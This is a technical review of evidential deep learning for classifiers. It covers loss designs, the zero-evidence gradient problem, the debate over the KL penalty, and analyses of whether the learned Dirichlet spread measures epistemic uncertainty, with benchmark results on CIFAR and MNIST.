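$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}))\big].$$

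For a familiar example, the target $\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$ is a sharp Dirichlet near the correct class's corner. The designer chooses its total concentration and gives the other classes a little probability, because putting it all on one class makes the loss hard to optimize. With three classes and a total concentration of 100, the target might be (98, 1, 1). For an out-of-distribution example, the target is a flat Dirichlet.

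This loss handles ambiguous inputs poorly. If similar images are labeled 0 half the time and 6 the other half, the combined target has two peaks in separate corners. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out, which makes the images look unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales addressed this in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) by swapping the two distributions in the divergence. Averaging over the labels then amounts to averaging the target parameters. Targets of (98, 1, 1) and (1, 98, 1) combine into (49.5, 49.5, 1), which has a single sharp peak between the corners, the correct shape for an ambiguous but familiar input.

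Choosing out-of-distribution examples is harder. Samples from the true out-of-domain distribution are unavailable, so researchers usually substitute another dataset, as *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) notes. The choice of substitute can greatly affect the results. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods, using random noise as the out-of-distribution training data for Prior Networks. It measured detection of unfamiliar images by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale up to 100. With digits as the familiar images and clothing as the unfamiliar ones, the original Prior Network scored 98.4 and EDL 98.1. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the Prior Network scored 44.0 and EDL 78.9, and the Prior Network classified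 only 27.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Random noise kept the comparison fair to methods that train without out-of-distribution data, but it is a poor substitute for photographs, so these results reflect the choice of examples more than what Prior Networks can do with good ones.

Sensoy and colleagues present it as a practical advantage that EDL needs no extra datasets. According to Gao and colleagues, however, a later study by a team including Sensoy and Kaplan found that standard EDL became less confident on difficult images near class boundaries but stayed highly confident on out-of-distribution ones. To fix this, the team generated artificial out-of-distribution examples for training. Other variants of EDL use real ones, for example by assigning them to an additional "unknown" class. Gao and colleagues object that suitable data are not always available. Generated examples avoid the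 need to collect data, but they cover only the kinds of unfamiliarity the generator can produce.

### Examples that teach the network nothing

In the 2018 experiments, EDL was about as accurate as an ordinary network on MNIST (99.3% against 99.4%) and more accurate on a five-class version of CIFAR-10 (83% against 76%). But it can be much less accurate than an ordinary network on harder problems. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) trained an evidential network with ReLU and the squared-error loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and it reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below a softmax network.

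Pandey and Yu had already traced the problem to what they call zero-evidence regions in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023). A training example is in such a region when the network outputs no evidence for any class. Training adjusts each logit $z_k$ according to the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k}\, g'(z_k),$$

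where $g'$ is the slope of the activation function. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs. If all of an example's logits are negative, the whole gradient is zero, however wrong the prediction. Only updates driven by other examples can then bring it back. The KL term does not help, because its gradient passes through the same slope and it never asks for more evidence for the correct class anyway.

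An ordinary softmax network behaves in the opposite way. The gradient of its loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. The gradient is therefore strongest, close to $-1$, when $p_y$ is near zero.

The slopes of softplus and the exponential approach zero as the logit becomes more negative, but never reach it. Pandey and colleagues prove that the exponential gives a larger gradient than softplus when every logit is negative, and they recommend it partly for this reason. The advantage is small, because the exponential's slope is $1 + e^{z}$ times softplus's. That factor is less than 2 for a negative logit $z$ and close to 1 for very negative logits, where both slopes are nearly zero. At a logit of $-1$ the slopes are 0.37 for the exponential and 0.27 for softplus, and at $-5$ both are about 0.0067.

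In a demonstration, Pandey and colleagues trained LeNet on four MNIST digits. The softmax version soon classified all four correctly. The evidential version, with ReLU and no KL term, learned two of them and output almost no evidence for the other two, so its accuracy was still 50% after 100 training steps.

Every example is unfamiliar at the start of training, and a network that correctly outputs zero evidence for them can lose the gradient it needs to learn. This problem is hard to remove because zero evidence is also the right output for unfamiliar inputs at test time.

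### Too much evidence, and settings that change the answer

The opposite failure is evidence that grows without limit. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the variance term, which reaches zero only when the evidence is infinite. For an input the network cannot classify at all, moving from $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (1,1,1)$ to $(8,8,8)$ leaves the error term at 0.667 but cuts the variance term from 0.167 to 0.027. Without the KL term, the network can therefore reduce its loss by increasing the evidence for every class while learning nothing about the label.

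Dropping the variance term removes this reward for balanced evidence, but training still pushes evidence for the correct class up without limit. With three classes and $e$ units of evidence, all for the correct one, the remaining error term is $6/(e+3)^2$, which always decreases as $e$ grows.

Large amounts of evidence for a wrong class can also be hard to remove. Under the loss $\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_y$, the gradient for a wrong class is $g'(z_k)/\alpha_0$. With ReLU or softplus, $g'$ is at most 1, so if a network has 1,000 units of mistaken evidence, the gradient is below 0.001. The exponential's slope grows with the evidence and largely cancels the division by $\alpha_0$, which is a stronger reason to use it than its behavior near zero.

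The exponential is capped to prevent overflow, which makes its slope zero for larger logits. In their 2024 work, Sensoy and colleagues therefore add 1 to the slope during training without changing the evidence. They introduced this to deal with the cap, but it should also keep the gradient from vanishing for very negative logits.

Results differ on which activation is best. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, softplus scored 85.5 at detecting unfamiliar images, compared with 82.4 for the exponential and 81.8 for ReLU. Pandey and colleagues compared accuracy instead, and found softplus and the exponential within 0.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In the same tests, ReLU averaged only 19.5% on CIFAR-10, with large differences between runs. The evidence against ReLU is thus much stronger than the evidence for preferring softplus or the exponential over the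 other.

The weight of the prior has a milder effect. Chen and colleagues replaced the 1 that EDL adds to each class's evidence with an adjustable number, and their detection score varied by nearly two points as this number went from 0.02 to 1.3. The best values on validation data were 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

The weight of the KL term can determine whether training works. When Chen and colleagues held it constant, EDL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 90% for weights up to 0.1, then dropped to 75.0% at a weight of 1 and 32.5% at about 5. On CIFAR-100, Pandey and colleagues found that a maximum weight of 1 cut accuracy to 34.3%, even though the calibration error looked excellent. Deng and colleagues cite a related theoretical criticism that, because EDL is sensitive to this weight, training does not reward a network for faithful estimates of its epistemic uncertainty.

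### Weighting classes by Fisher information

Deng and colleagues designed $\mathcal{I}$-EDL to handle ambiguous examples. An untidy 4 may look much like a 9, but its label is simply "4", so the standard loss penalizes all evidence for 9. $\mathcal{I}$-EDL reduces this penalty using Fisher information, which measures how much a draw from a distribution reveals about its parameters. For a Dirichlet, the information associated with class $k$ depends mainly on $\psi^{(1)}(\alpha_k)$, where $\psi^{(1)}$ is the derivative of the digamma function, and it falls as evidence for that class grows.

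The new loss multiplies each class's error and variance terms by this quantity:

$$\sum_k \left[ (y_k - m_k)^2 + \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0+1} \right] \psi^{(1)}(\alpha_k).$$

A class with no evidence gets a weight of 1.64, and a class with seven units gets 0.13, so the loss now penalizes evidence for 9 less when the network has found a lot of it. A separate term discourages excessive evidence overall, and the original KL term remains. The drawback is that confident mistakes are also penalized less, because the formula cannot distinguish them from plausible second readings.

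Deng and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.6% to 89.2%, and the score for detecting house numbers rose from 79.1 to 83.0. They also tested few-shot learning, in which a classifier gets only a few examples of each class. With five classes and five examples of each, the detection score rose from 76.5 to 82.5. The new weights alone raised it to 81.8, and the term against excessive evidence alone raised it to 79.7.

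$\mathcal{I}$-EDL's CIFAR-10 gains over EDL largely disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained both methods under the same conditions. EDL and $\mathcal{I}$-EDL had almost equal accuracy, 88.5% and 88.4%. $\mathcal{I}$-EDL was still better at detecting house numbers, but averaged over six unfamiliar datasets it scored 82.0 to EDL's 82.3. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from a weakly trained baseline. The few-shot gains are larger, but Chen and colleagues' few-shot figures for both methods are so close to the original ones that they probably don't come from an independent test.

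### Removing parts of the loss

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and simplified EDL. Their first version, R-EDL, makes the prior weight adjustable and drops the variance term. Re-EDL also drops the KL term, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k (y_k - m_k)^2, \qquad m_k = \frac{e_k + \lambda}{\sum_j e_j + K\lambda}.$$

This is a plug-in loss, meaning that it scores only the mean of the Dirichlet. It still depends on the total evidence because of the prior, $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were zero, multiplying all the evidence by ten would not change the loss. With a positive $\lambda$, the network must produce substantial evidence to bring the correct class's probability close to 1.

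They tested every combination of the three changes on CIFAR-10, averaging the detection score over six unfamiliar datasets and five training runs:

| Prior weight | Variance term | KL term | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Kept | Kept | 82.3 (EDL) |
| Tuned | Kept | Kept | 83.8 |
| Standard | Dropped | Kept | 82.4 |
| Standard | Kept | Dropped | 84.5 |
| Tuned | Dropped | Kept | 83.7 (R-EDL) |
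| Tuned | Kept | Dropped | 84.5 |
| Standard | Dropped | Dropped | 85.1 |
| Tuned | Dropped | Dropped | 85.5 (Re-EDL) |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the KL term. Tuning the prior helps when the KL term is present but adds almost nothing without it. Dropping the variance term alone has no measurable effect, which fits the observation that the error term also rewards unlimited evidence. Scores typically varied by 0.8 to 1.8 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

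The full simplification still compares well with methods that need more computation. A single Re-EDL network scored 85.5, against 84.5 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and 85.9 for an ensemble of 25. However, the ensembles were more accurate, at 92.6% and 93.0%, compared with 90.1% for Re-EDL.

### Restoring the missing gradient

Pandey and colleagues kept the KL term and added a new one for examples with little evidence. If the correct class's logit $z_y$ is negative, their generalized regularized models (GRED) add

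$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{cor}} = -u\, z_y,$$

where $u$ is the vacuity, which they treat as a fixed weight. If $z_y$ is positive, the term is zero. It acts on the logit directly, so the activation's vanishing slope does not matter. For an example with no evidence, $u = 1$ and the gradient is $-1$, the same strong push that a softmax network would receive. As evidence accumulates, the vacuity falls and the term fades. They also propose an activation that equals $e^z$ for negative logits and $z + 1$ for positive ones, which avoids the exponential's explosive growth.

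The new term made little difference on standard benchmarks. With the exponential activation, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 95.4% on CIFAR-10, from 75.8% to 76.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.0% to 90.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. The gains were large in conditions that push many examples toward zero evidence. On CIFAR-100 with a KL weight of 1, GRED kept its accuracy at about 70%, while standard EDL fell to 34.3%. In few-shot tests with 100 classes and five examples of each, GRED raised accuracy from 49% to 77%.

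GRED also improved few-shot detection of unfamiliar images. In tests by Pandey and colleagues with a KL weight of 1, it raised the detection score from 0.633 to 0.882, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They computed the score from the top class's probability rather than the vacuity, so it does not directly test whether the amount of evidence became more meaningful.

### Whether to keep the KL term

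Chen and colleagues regard the KL term as nonessential and usually harmful. Sensoy and colleagues justified it as a way to remove evidence from examples the network cannot classify, but it reaches its minimum only when every wrong class has zero evidence on every training example, which Chen and colleagues consider unreasonable. A badly written 3 may look like an 8, and a person would count this as some evidence for 8. They think suppressing such evidence discards information that helps to identify unfamiliar images.

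Pandey and colleagues call the KL term essential for correcting mistaken evidence. When they trained on CIFAR-100 without it, almost all test predictions had low vacuity, right or wrong. When they altered the images to cause errors, vacuity rose only in networks trained with the term. They found similar overconfidence in a face-restoration model that chooses among 1,024 possible codes for each part of an image. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough to make the low-vacuity predictions more accurate than the rest. They agree that too large a KL weight reduces accuracy, so they pair the term with their correction for zero-evidence examples.

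The two groups mostly measured different things. Chen and colleagues' detection score depends only on whether familiar images rank above unfamiliar ones, not on how much evidence either receives. In their measurements, dropping the KL term from standard EDL improved the ranking but raised the average evidence for unfamiliar images from 29 units to 471. In a ten-class problem, those amounts correspond to vacuities of 0.26 and 0.02, so without the term the typical unfamiliar image appeared to have overwhelming support.

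Chen and colleagues also found that the term helped when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images. R-EDL, which keeps the term, was better than Re-EDL at both classifying the noisy images and telling them apart from clean ones. They suggest that the term reduces overfitting by limiting the size of the outputs.

A system that only ranks its inputs and sets its cutoff using validation data can probably do without the KL term on problems like CIFAR-10. The case for keeping the term is much stronger when a decision depends on the amount of evidence itself, as in Sensoy and colleagues' risk-aware classifiers. These classifiers encode how serious each kind of mistake is in a prior that should dominate the prediction when evidence is scarce. With ten classes, that prior has a total weight of 10, so 471 units of misleading evidence would leave it with almost no influence.

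## Whether the learned uncertainty is epistemic

An evidential classifier's total concentration $\alpha_0$ should reflect how much the training data supports a prediction. If $\alpha_0$ measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty it implies for familiar inputs must shrink as the training set grows, and eventually vanish. The size of that uncertainty must also match how much the prediction would vary among classifiers trained on newly drawn training sets of the same size.

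Tossing a coin amounts to a classification problem with no input, and it illustrates both tests. If many people each toss a fair coin $N$ times and estimate the probability of heads by the share they observe, their estimates have a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, which is 0.05 for 100 tosses and 0.005 for 10,000. Adding the observed counts to a flat prior passes both tests. After 50 heads and 50 tails the Dirichlet is (51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.049, and after 5,000 of each it is (5001, 5001), with a standard deviation of 0.005. An evidential network instead gets its Dirichlet parameters by minimizing a loss, so whether it passes depends on which spread gives the lowest loss.

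### Why labels do not determine the spread

Minimizing a loss works well for learning ordinary probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports $p$. Under squared error the expected loss is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting one's actual belief always minimizes the expected loss, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error and cross-entropy are both strictly proper, which is why a classifier trained with either one can learn the true class probabilities from enough labels.

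Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the definition to second-order distributions. Suppose a forecaster's belief is a distribution $Q$ over probability vectors, and the forecaster reports $\hat{Q}$. From the forecaster's point of view, the label arises in two steps: a vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ comes from $Q$, and then a label $y$ comes from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi} \sim Q}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \boldsymbol{\pi}}\big[L(\hat{Q}, y)\big] = \sum_k m_k\, L(\hat{Q}, k), \qquad m_k = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\pi_k].$$

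The right-hand side contains only the mean of $Q$. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both have a mean of 1/2, so any given report has the same expected loss under either belief, and whichever report is best under one is also best under the other. Therefore, no loss computed from labels can be strictly proper for second-order distributions.

The theorem in the 2023 paper is meant to rule out even the weaker property, that a truthful report is among those that minimize the expected loss, for two groups of losses. Losses in the first group always fall when the mean probability of the observed class rises. Losses in the second can favor a flatter prediction even when it gives the observed class a lower mean probability, as losses with a KL penalty do. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these groups do not cover every loss. The result for the first group also seems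 too strong as stated. With two classes, the loss $(1 - m_y)^2$ meets the condition for that group, yet a truthful report always minimizes the expected loss. Every other report with the same mean also minimizes it, however, so this loss still does not favor one spread over another.

They say the difficulty arises because the network outputs a distribution over probability vectors but is trained only on labels. Fitting such a distribution in the usual statistical way would require a sample of probability vectors, but each input has only one true vector. They conclude that learning the distribution requires a prior, which will influence the amount of uncertainty.

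In earlier work, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined what the existing losses reward instead. EDL averages an ordinary loss over the Dirichlet. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean is never larger than the average loss:

$$L(\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\pi}], y) \le \mathbb{E}[L(\boldsymbol{\pi}, y)].$$

Without a penalty, putting all the probability on a single vector, the observed class frequencies, minimizes the loss for any sample size. For example, after a single coin toss that lands heads, the loss-minimizing output is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

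The KL penalty prevents this collapse by raising the loss for concentrated outputs, but its weight $\lambda$ then influences how concentrated the output is. Bengs and colleagues set out two requirements for a suitable loss. First, as data accumulate, expected uncertainty must never rise and must fall at some point. Second, the output must converge to certainty about the true probabilities. They argued that a large $\lambda$ violates the second requirement, while a very small one leaves the output completely certain at every sample size.

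### A target set by the penalty weight

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly where a wide class of losses leads. The simplest member combines the averaged cross-entropy with a penalty for departing from a prior:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}[-\log \pi_y] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{prior}})\big).$$

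Let $\boldsymbol{\eta}(x)$ be the true label probabilities for input $x$. Averaging over labels turns the first term into $\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}[-\sum_k \eta_k \log \pi_k]$. This term can move inside the KL divergence, where it multiplies the prior density by $\prod_k \pi_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}$. Observed counts multiply a prior in exactly the same way, so the result is another Dirichlet:

$$\mathbb{E}_y[\mathcal{L}] = \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{prior}} + \boldsymbol{\eta}(x)/\lambda)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

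The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so training pulls the output toward

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}(x) = \boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{prior}} + \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}(x)}{\lambda}.$$

This target contains the true probabilities and the penalty weight, but not the number of training examples. For a fair coin with a flat prior it gives the following outputs, with entropies in nats:

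| $\lambda$ | $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ | Vacuity | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.02 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.17 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.67 | 0.553 | 0.140 |

The quantity $1/\lambda$ takes the place of the number of tosses. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the output is what counting would give after 100 balanced tosses, whether the real number was ten or a million. Its standard deviation of 0.049 is about right for 100 tosses, but it is about a third of the correct value for ten tosses and ten times the correct value for 10,000. An uneven sample would change the mean, because the observed frequencies would replace $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, but $\alpha_0$ would still be 102. The expected entropy, which should measure the coin's own randomness, also changes with $\lambda$, although the entropy of a fair coin is always 0.693.

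For a classifier with $K$ classes and a flat prior, the target total is $K + 1/\lambda$ for every familiar input, whether common or rare, clear or ambiguous. Shen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 in most of their experiments. With ten classes, this gives a target vacuity of 0.001 everywhere in the training distribution.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. It covers PostNet, NatPN, the reverse-KL version of Prior Networks, and Belief Matching, a method from *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) that uses the loss above. Although PostNet's formula multiplies a density by the number of training examples, the loss can still pull the total toward the same fixed value, because the encoder can rescale the features and so change the density.

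The original EDL loss is harder to analyze. With squared error the target has no closed form, though it still does not depend on the sample size. The version that Shen and colleagues analyze also penalizes all evidence, whereas the original exempts evidence for the correct class. The coin is simple enough to work out directly. For an output of $(a, a)$ and a fair coin, the original loss is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(2a+1)} + \lambda\left(\log a - 1 + \frac{1}{a}\right).$$

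The loss is lowest at $a \approx 25$ when $\lambda = 0.01$, at 2.8 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and at 1.12 when $\lambda = 1$, the weight that the original training schedule reaches in its tenth epoch. At that weight, the vacuity for a coin known to be fair is 0.89, close to total ignorance. For a coin that always lands heads, the same loss pushes the vacuity to zero. Vacuity in the original method can therefore be high simply because an outcome is random. Bengs and colleagues explained the intuition in 2022. When the coin is fair, an output concentrated around 1/2 gains very little over a flat one, so a flat output means "knowing the prediction does not matter" rather than not knowing the coin's bias.

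Shen and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 proofs about the penalty. The proofs use 0 as the entropy of a point mass, but for a continuous distribution it is $-\infty$. With the correct value, a point mass has an infinite penalty for any positive weight $\lambda$, so the claim about very small weights fails. The claim about large weights, that the uncertainty does not vanish as data accumulate, then holds for every positive weight.

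### Comparing the output with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) turns the other test, agreement with retraining, into a definition. The reference distribution for an input $x$ is the distribution of an ordinary classifier's prediction for $x$ over all possible training sets of size $N$, with the classifier retrained on each set. An evidential network with a comparable architecture and loss should output a distribution close to this one.

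This is a reasonable but incomplete benchmark for epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference distribution depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer. Its spread also measures only disagreement among retrained networks, so if they all make the same mistake, the distribution will be narrow even though it is wrong.

Their analysis separates two ways of building a loss. One scores the mean of the Dirichlet, as in $\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_y$. Many Dirichlets share a mean, so without a penalty this loss leaves the spread undetermined. Re-EDL, Chen and colleagues' simplified version, also scores only the mean. If an input's label is split evenly between all the classes and the network gives every class the same amount of evidence, the loss is the same whatever that amount is. The other way is to average the loss over the Dirichlet, as the original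 EDL does. A sufficiently flexible network can then minimize the loss by outputting point masses, as in the coin example.

Penalties remove these problems but do not produce the right spread. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty weight as setting an uncertainty budget for the training examples. They prove that for any source of data there is some weight and some input for which the output differs from the reference. This result is weak because it leaves open whether a well-chosen weight could bring the output close to the reference, so their simulations matter more.

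In the simulations, they drew inputs uniformly between 0 and 0.5 and assigned the positive label with probability $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They approximated the reference by training small networks on 100 resampled training sets, with set sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. They then trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers and compared their 95% intervals with the reference's for inputs between 0 and 1, half of which lay outside the training range.

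Averaging the loss without a penalty gave extremely narrow intervals, even with 100 examples. A penalty weight of 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Scoring the mean gave wider intervals that could look very different when the researchers retrained on the same data. They also tried six weights from 0 to 0.5 and measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance stayed fairly large for every weight, inside and outside the training range.

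A longer experiment repeated training 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, for up to 15,000 epochs. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the parameters were still growing at the end, so the amount of evidence depended on when training stopped. With the loss that scores the mean, the parameters varied widely with the random starting weights. A penalty reduced both effects. This suggests that the penalty's main benefit is stable training, but stable outputs can still have the wrong spread.

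The simulations used one input variable and two classes. Only a simulation can test this closely, because the reference requires unlimited new data from a known source. Shen and colleagues trained several evidential methods with larger networks on image sets of increasing size, and two of their results match the theorem. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant. Changing $\lambda$ changed the expected entropy, although the labels were as random as before.

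### What the total concentration detects

EDL can nevertheless be good at recognizing unfamiliar images. The theorem does not contradict this, because it describes only inputs from the training distribution. Shen and colleagues explain the success by comparing EDL to an energy-based detector. For a classifier with logits $z_k$, the energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the energy score $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ equals $-\log \alpha_0$. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains a classifier to give familiar inputs an energy below one threshold and unfamiliar inputs an energy above another. With thresholds of $-\log(1/\lambda)$ and $-\log K$, these goals are nearly the same as those of EDL, which aims for an $\alpha_0$ of about $1/\lambda$ for familiar inputs and $K$ for unfamiliar ones. On this reading, $\alpha_0$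 is a familiarity score on a scale that the designer chooses.

The comparison fits Prior Networks best, because they train on unfamiliar examples. The losses for Belief Matching and the original EDL cover only familiar inputs, so they don't directly lower $\alpha_0$ on unfamiliar ones. Detecting unfamiliar inputs then depends on how the network extrapolates, for example on whether those inputs produce weaker activations.

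If this reading is right, the distribution over probabilities should not be essential. To check, Shen and colleagues replaced the loss with an ordinary squared difference,

$$\big\| \log \boldsymbol{\alpha}(x) - \log(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{prior}} + \mathbf{e}_y/\lambda) \big\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_y$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 elsewhere. This formula simply asks the network for one large number and $K-1$ small ones. Networks trained this way were about as good as before at detecting unfamiliar images and ambiguous ones. The researchers also varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always improved detection. At the smallest value, the target for each familiar image is 10,000 units of evidence. That number widens the contrast with unfamiliar images but has no connection to how many similar images were in the training set.

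They then compared nine methods. Three of them learn from a collection of ordinary predictions. Ensemble distillation uses 100 separately trained networks, dropout distillation uses 100 random passes through one network, and bootstrap distillation, their own proposal, uses 100 networks trained on different subsets of the data. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The first column averages the scores for using mutual information to detect house numbers, clothing, Tiny-ImageNet photographs and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The next two show how well the top class's probability separates a network's errors from its correct answers.

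| Method | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 92.9 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 62.9% |
| $\mathcal{I}$-EDL | 89.9 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 55.9% |
| Belief Matching | 94.3 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 54.3% |
| PostNet | 91.8 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 58.0% |
| NatPN | 20.0 | 86.4 | 82.2 | 56.0% |
| Prior Network (reverse KL) | 76.0 | 86.6 | 81.8 | 57.9% |
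| Ensemble distillation | 93.3 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 65.0% |
| Dropout distillation | 87.8 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 61.0% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 94.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation is only 0.6 points better than Belief Matching at detecting unfamiliar images, so a network can do this task well without accurately measuring its epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues report a larger advantage for ensemble and bootstrap distillation on CIFAR-100.

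Some of the low scores are due more to implementation than to the principle behind the method. NatPN's score of 20 means that its mutual information was usually lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Measuring the spread of the same Dirichlets by their differential entropy raises the score to 63.0. The Prior Network used CIFAR-100 as its source of unfamiliar examples, and its detection improved when the researchers removed batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using statistics from each training batch.

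The results on errors do not support the paper's claim that distillation has a clear advantage in selective classification. $\mathcal{I}$-EDL has the highest score on both datasets, although its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is almost ten points below that of bootstrap distillation. These scores also cannot show whether the uncertainty is epistemic, because the top class's probability depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, which can stay the same whatever the value of $\alpha_0$. The comparison does not include an ordinary softmax network, so it doesn't show whether the Dirichlet helped.

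### When a ranking is enough

Jürgens and colleagues themselves partly defend EDL, noting that many applications need only relative uncertainty. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs works if those inputs usually receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones, because the designer can set the cutoff on validation data. Multiplying all the evidence by ten would not change how inputs rank by vacuity, and $\lambda$ can then be tuned like any other hyperparameter.

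This defense covers the detection results on CIFAR-10, but it is weaker for comparisons among familiar inputs. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 5,000 scans of one disease and 50 of another. Retrained networks would probably disagree more about the second disease. If learning about each disease were like estimating the bias of a separate coin, the spread would be ten times as large for the second. But the loss that Shen and colleagues analyze sets the same target total for both. A real network won't reach that target exactly, so its vacuity may still rank the diseases correctly, but the loss does not ensure this.

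A ranking also cannot support decisions that depend on the amount of evidence, such as those a risk-aware classifier makes. It does not show whether another 1,000 scans have made the classifier better informed, because the total evidence may not change.

### Learning the spread from many networks

The negative result of Bengs and colleagues (2023) concerns losses that compare a second-order distribution with labels. Distillation instead gives that distribution a direct target. A set of separately trained networks produces a sample of probability vectors for each input, and one network can then learn the Dirichlet distribution that fits them best. These vectors describe variation among models, as epistemic uncertainty should, rather than variation in nature.

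Ensemble members trained on the same data differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the data. Bootstrap distillation also varies the training data, which brings it closer to the reference distribution. Shen and colleagues train 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training set, and distill their predictions into one Dirichlet. In their experiment on sample size, the mutual information of this Dirichlet fell steadily as the training set grew, while that of the other methods did not.

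It therefore passes the first test in practice. Passing the second would take some adjustment, because the 80% subsets overlap heavily and so vary less than fresh training sets would. For a coin, the share of heads in a random 80% of the tosses has a standard deviation only half as large as the share in a fresh sample of the original size. A designer could correct for this factor with a coin, but the right correction for a deep network is unclear, partly because random starting weights also add variation.

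Distillation also requires teacher networks that agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which Shen and colleagues state as an assumption. The distilled network can still extrapolate badly, as it did with the three spiral-shaped classes, and a single Dirichlet cannot represent two separate clusters of predictions.

Training the teachers still takes a lot of compute. Using fewer of them would reduce it, but Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 bootstrap networks and found that detection improved with more of them, especially on CIFAR-100.

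### A Bayesian defense

Another defense treats the EDL loss as a form of Bayesian updating. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016), which Bengs and colleagues discuss, shows that a Bayesian posterior minimizes the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. With the logarithmic loss, this is ordinary Bayesian inference. The Belief Matching loss has the same two parts, so the resulting Dirichlet can look like a posterior.

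The difference is how often the prior is applied. Bayesian updating adds the losses for all $N$ observations and applies one penalty to the total. Dividing by $N$ gives the average loss plus a penalty of weight $1/N$. EDL applies a penalty of fixed weight to every example, so the prior never loses influence as data accumulate. For the coin, setting $\lambda = 1/N$ fixes this, because the formula $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{prior}} + \boldsymbol{\eta}/\lambda$, with observed frequencies in place of $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, becomes the prior plus the actual counts.

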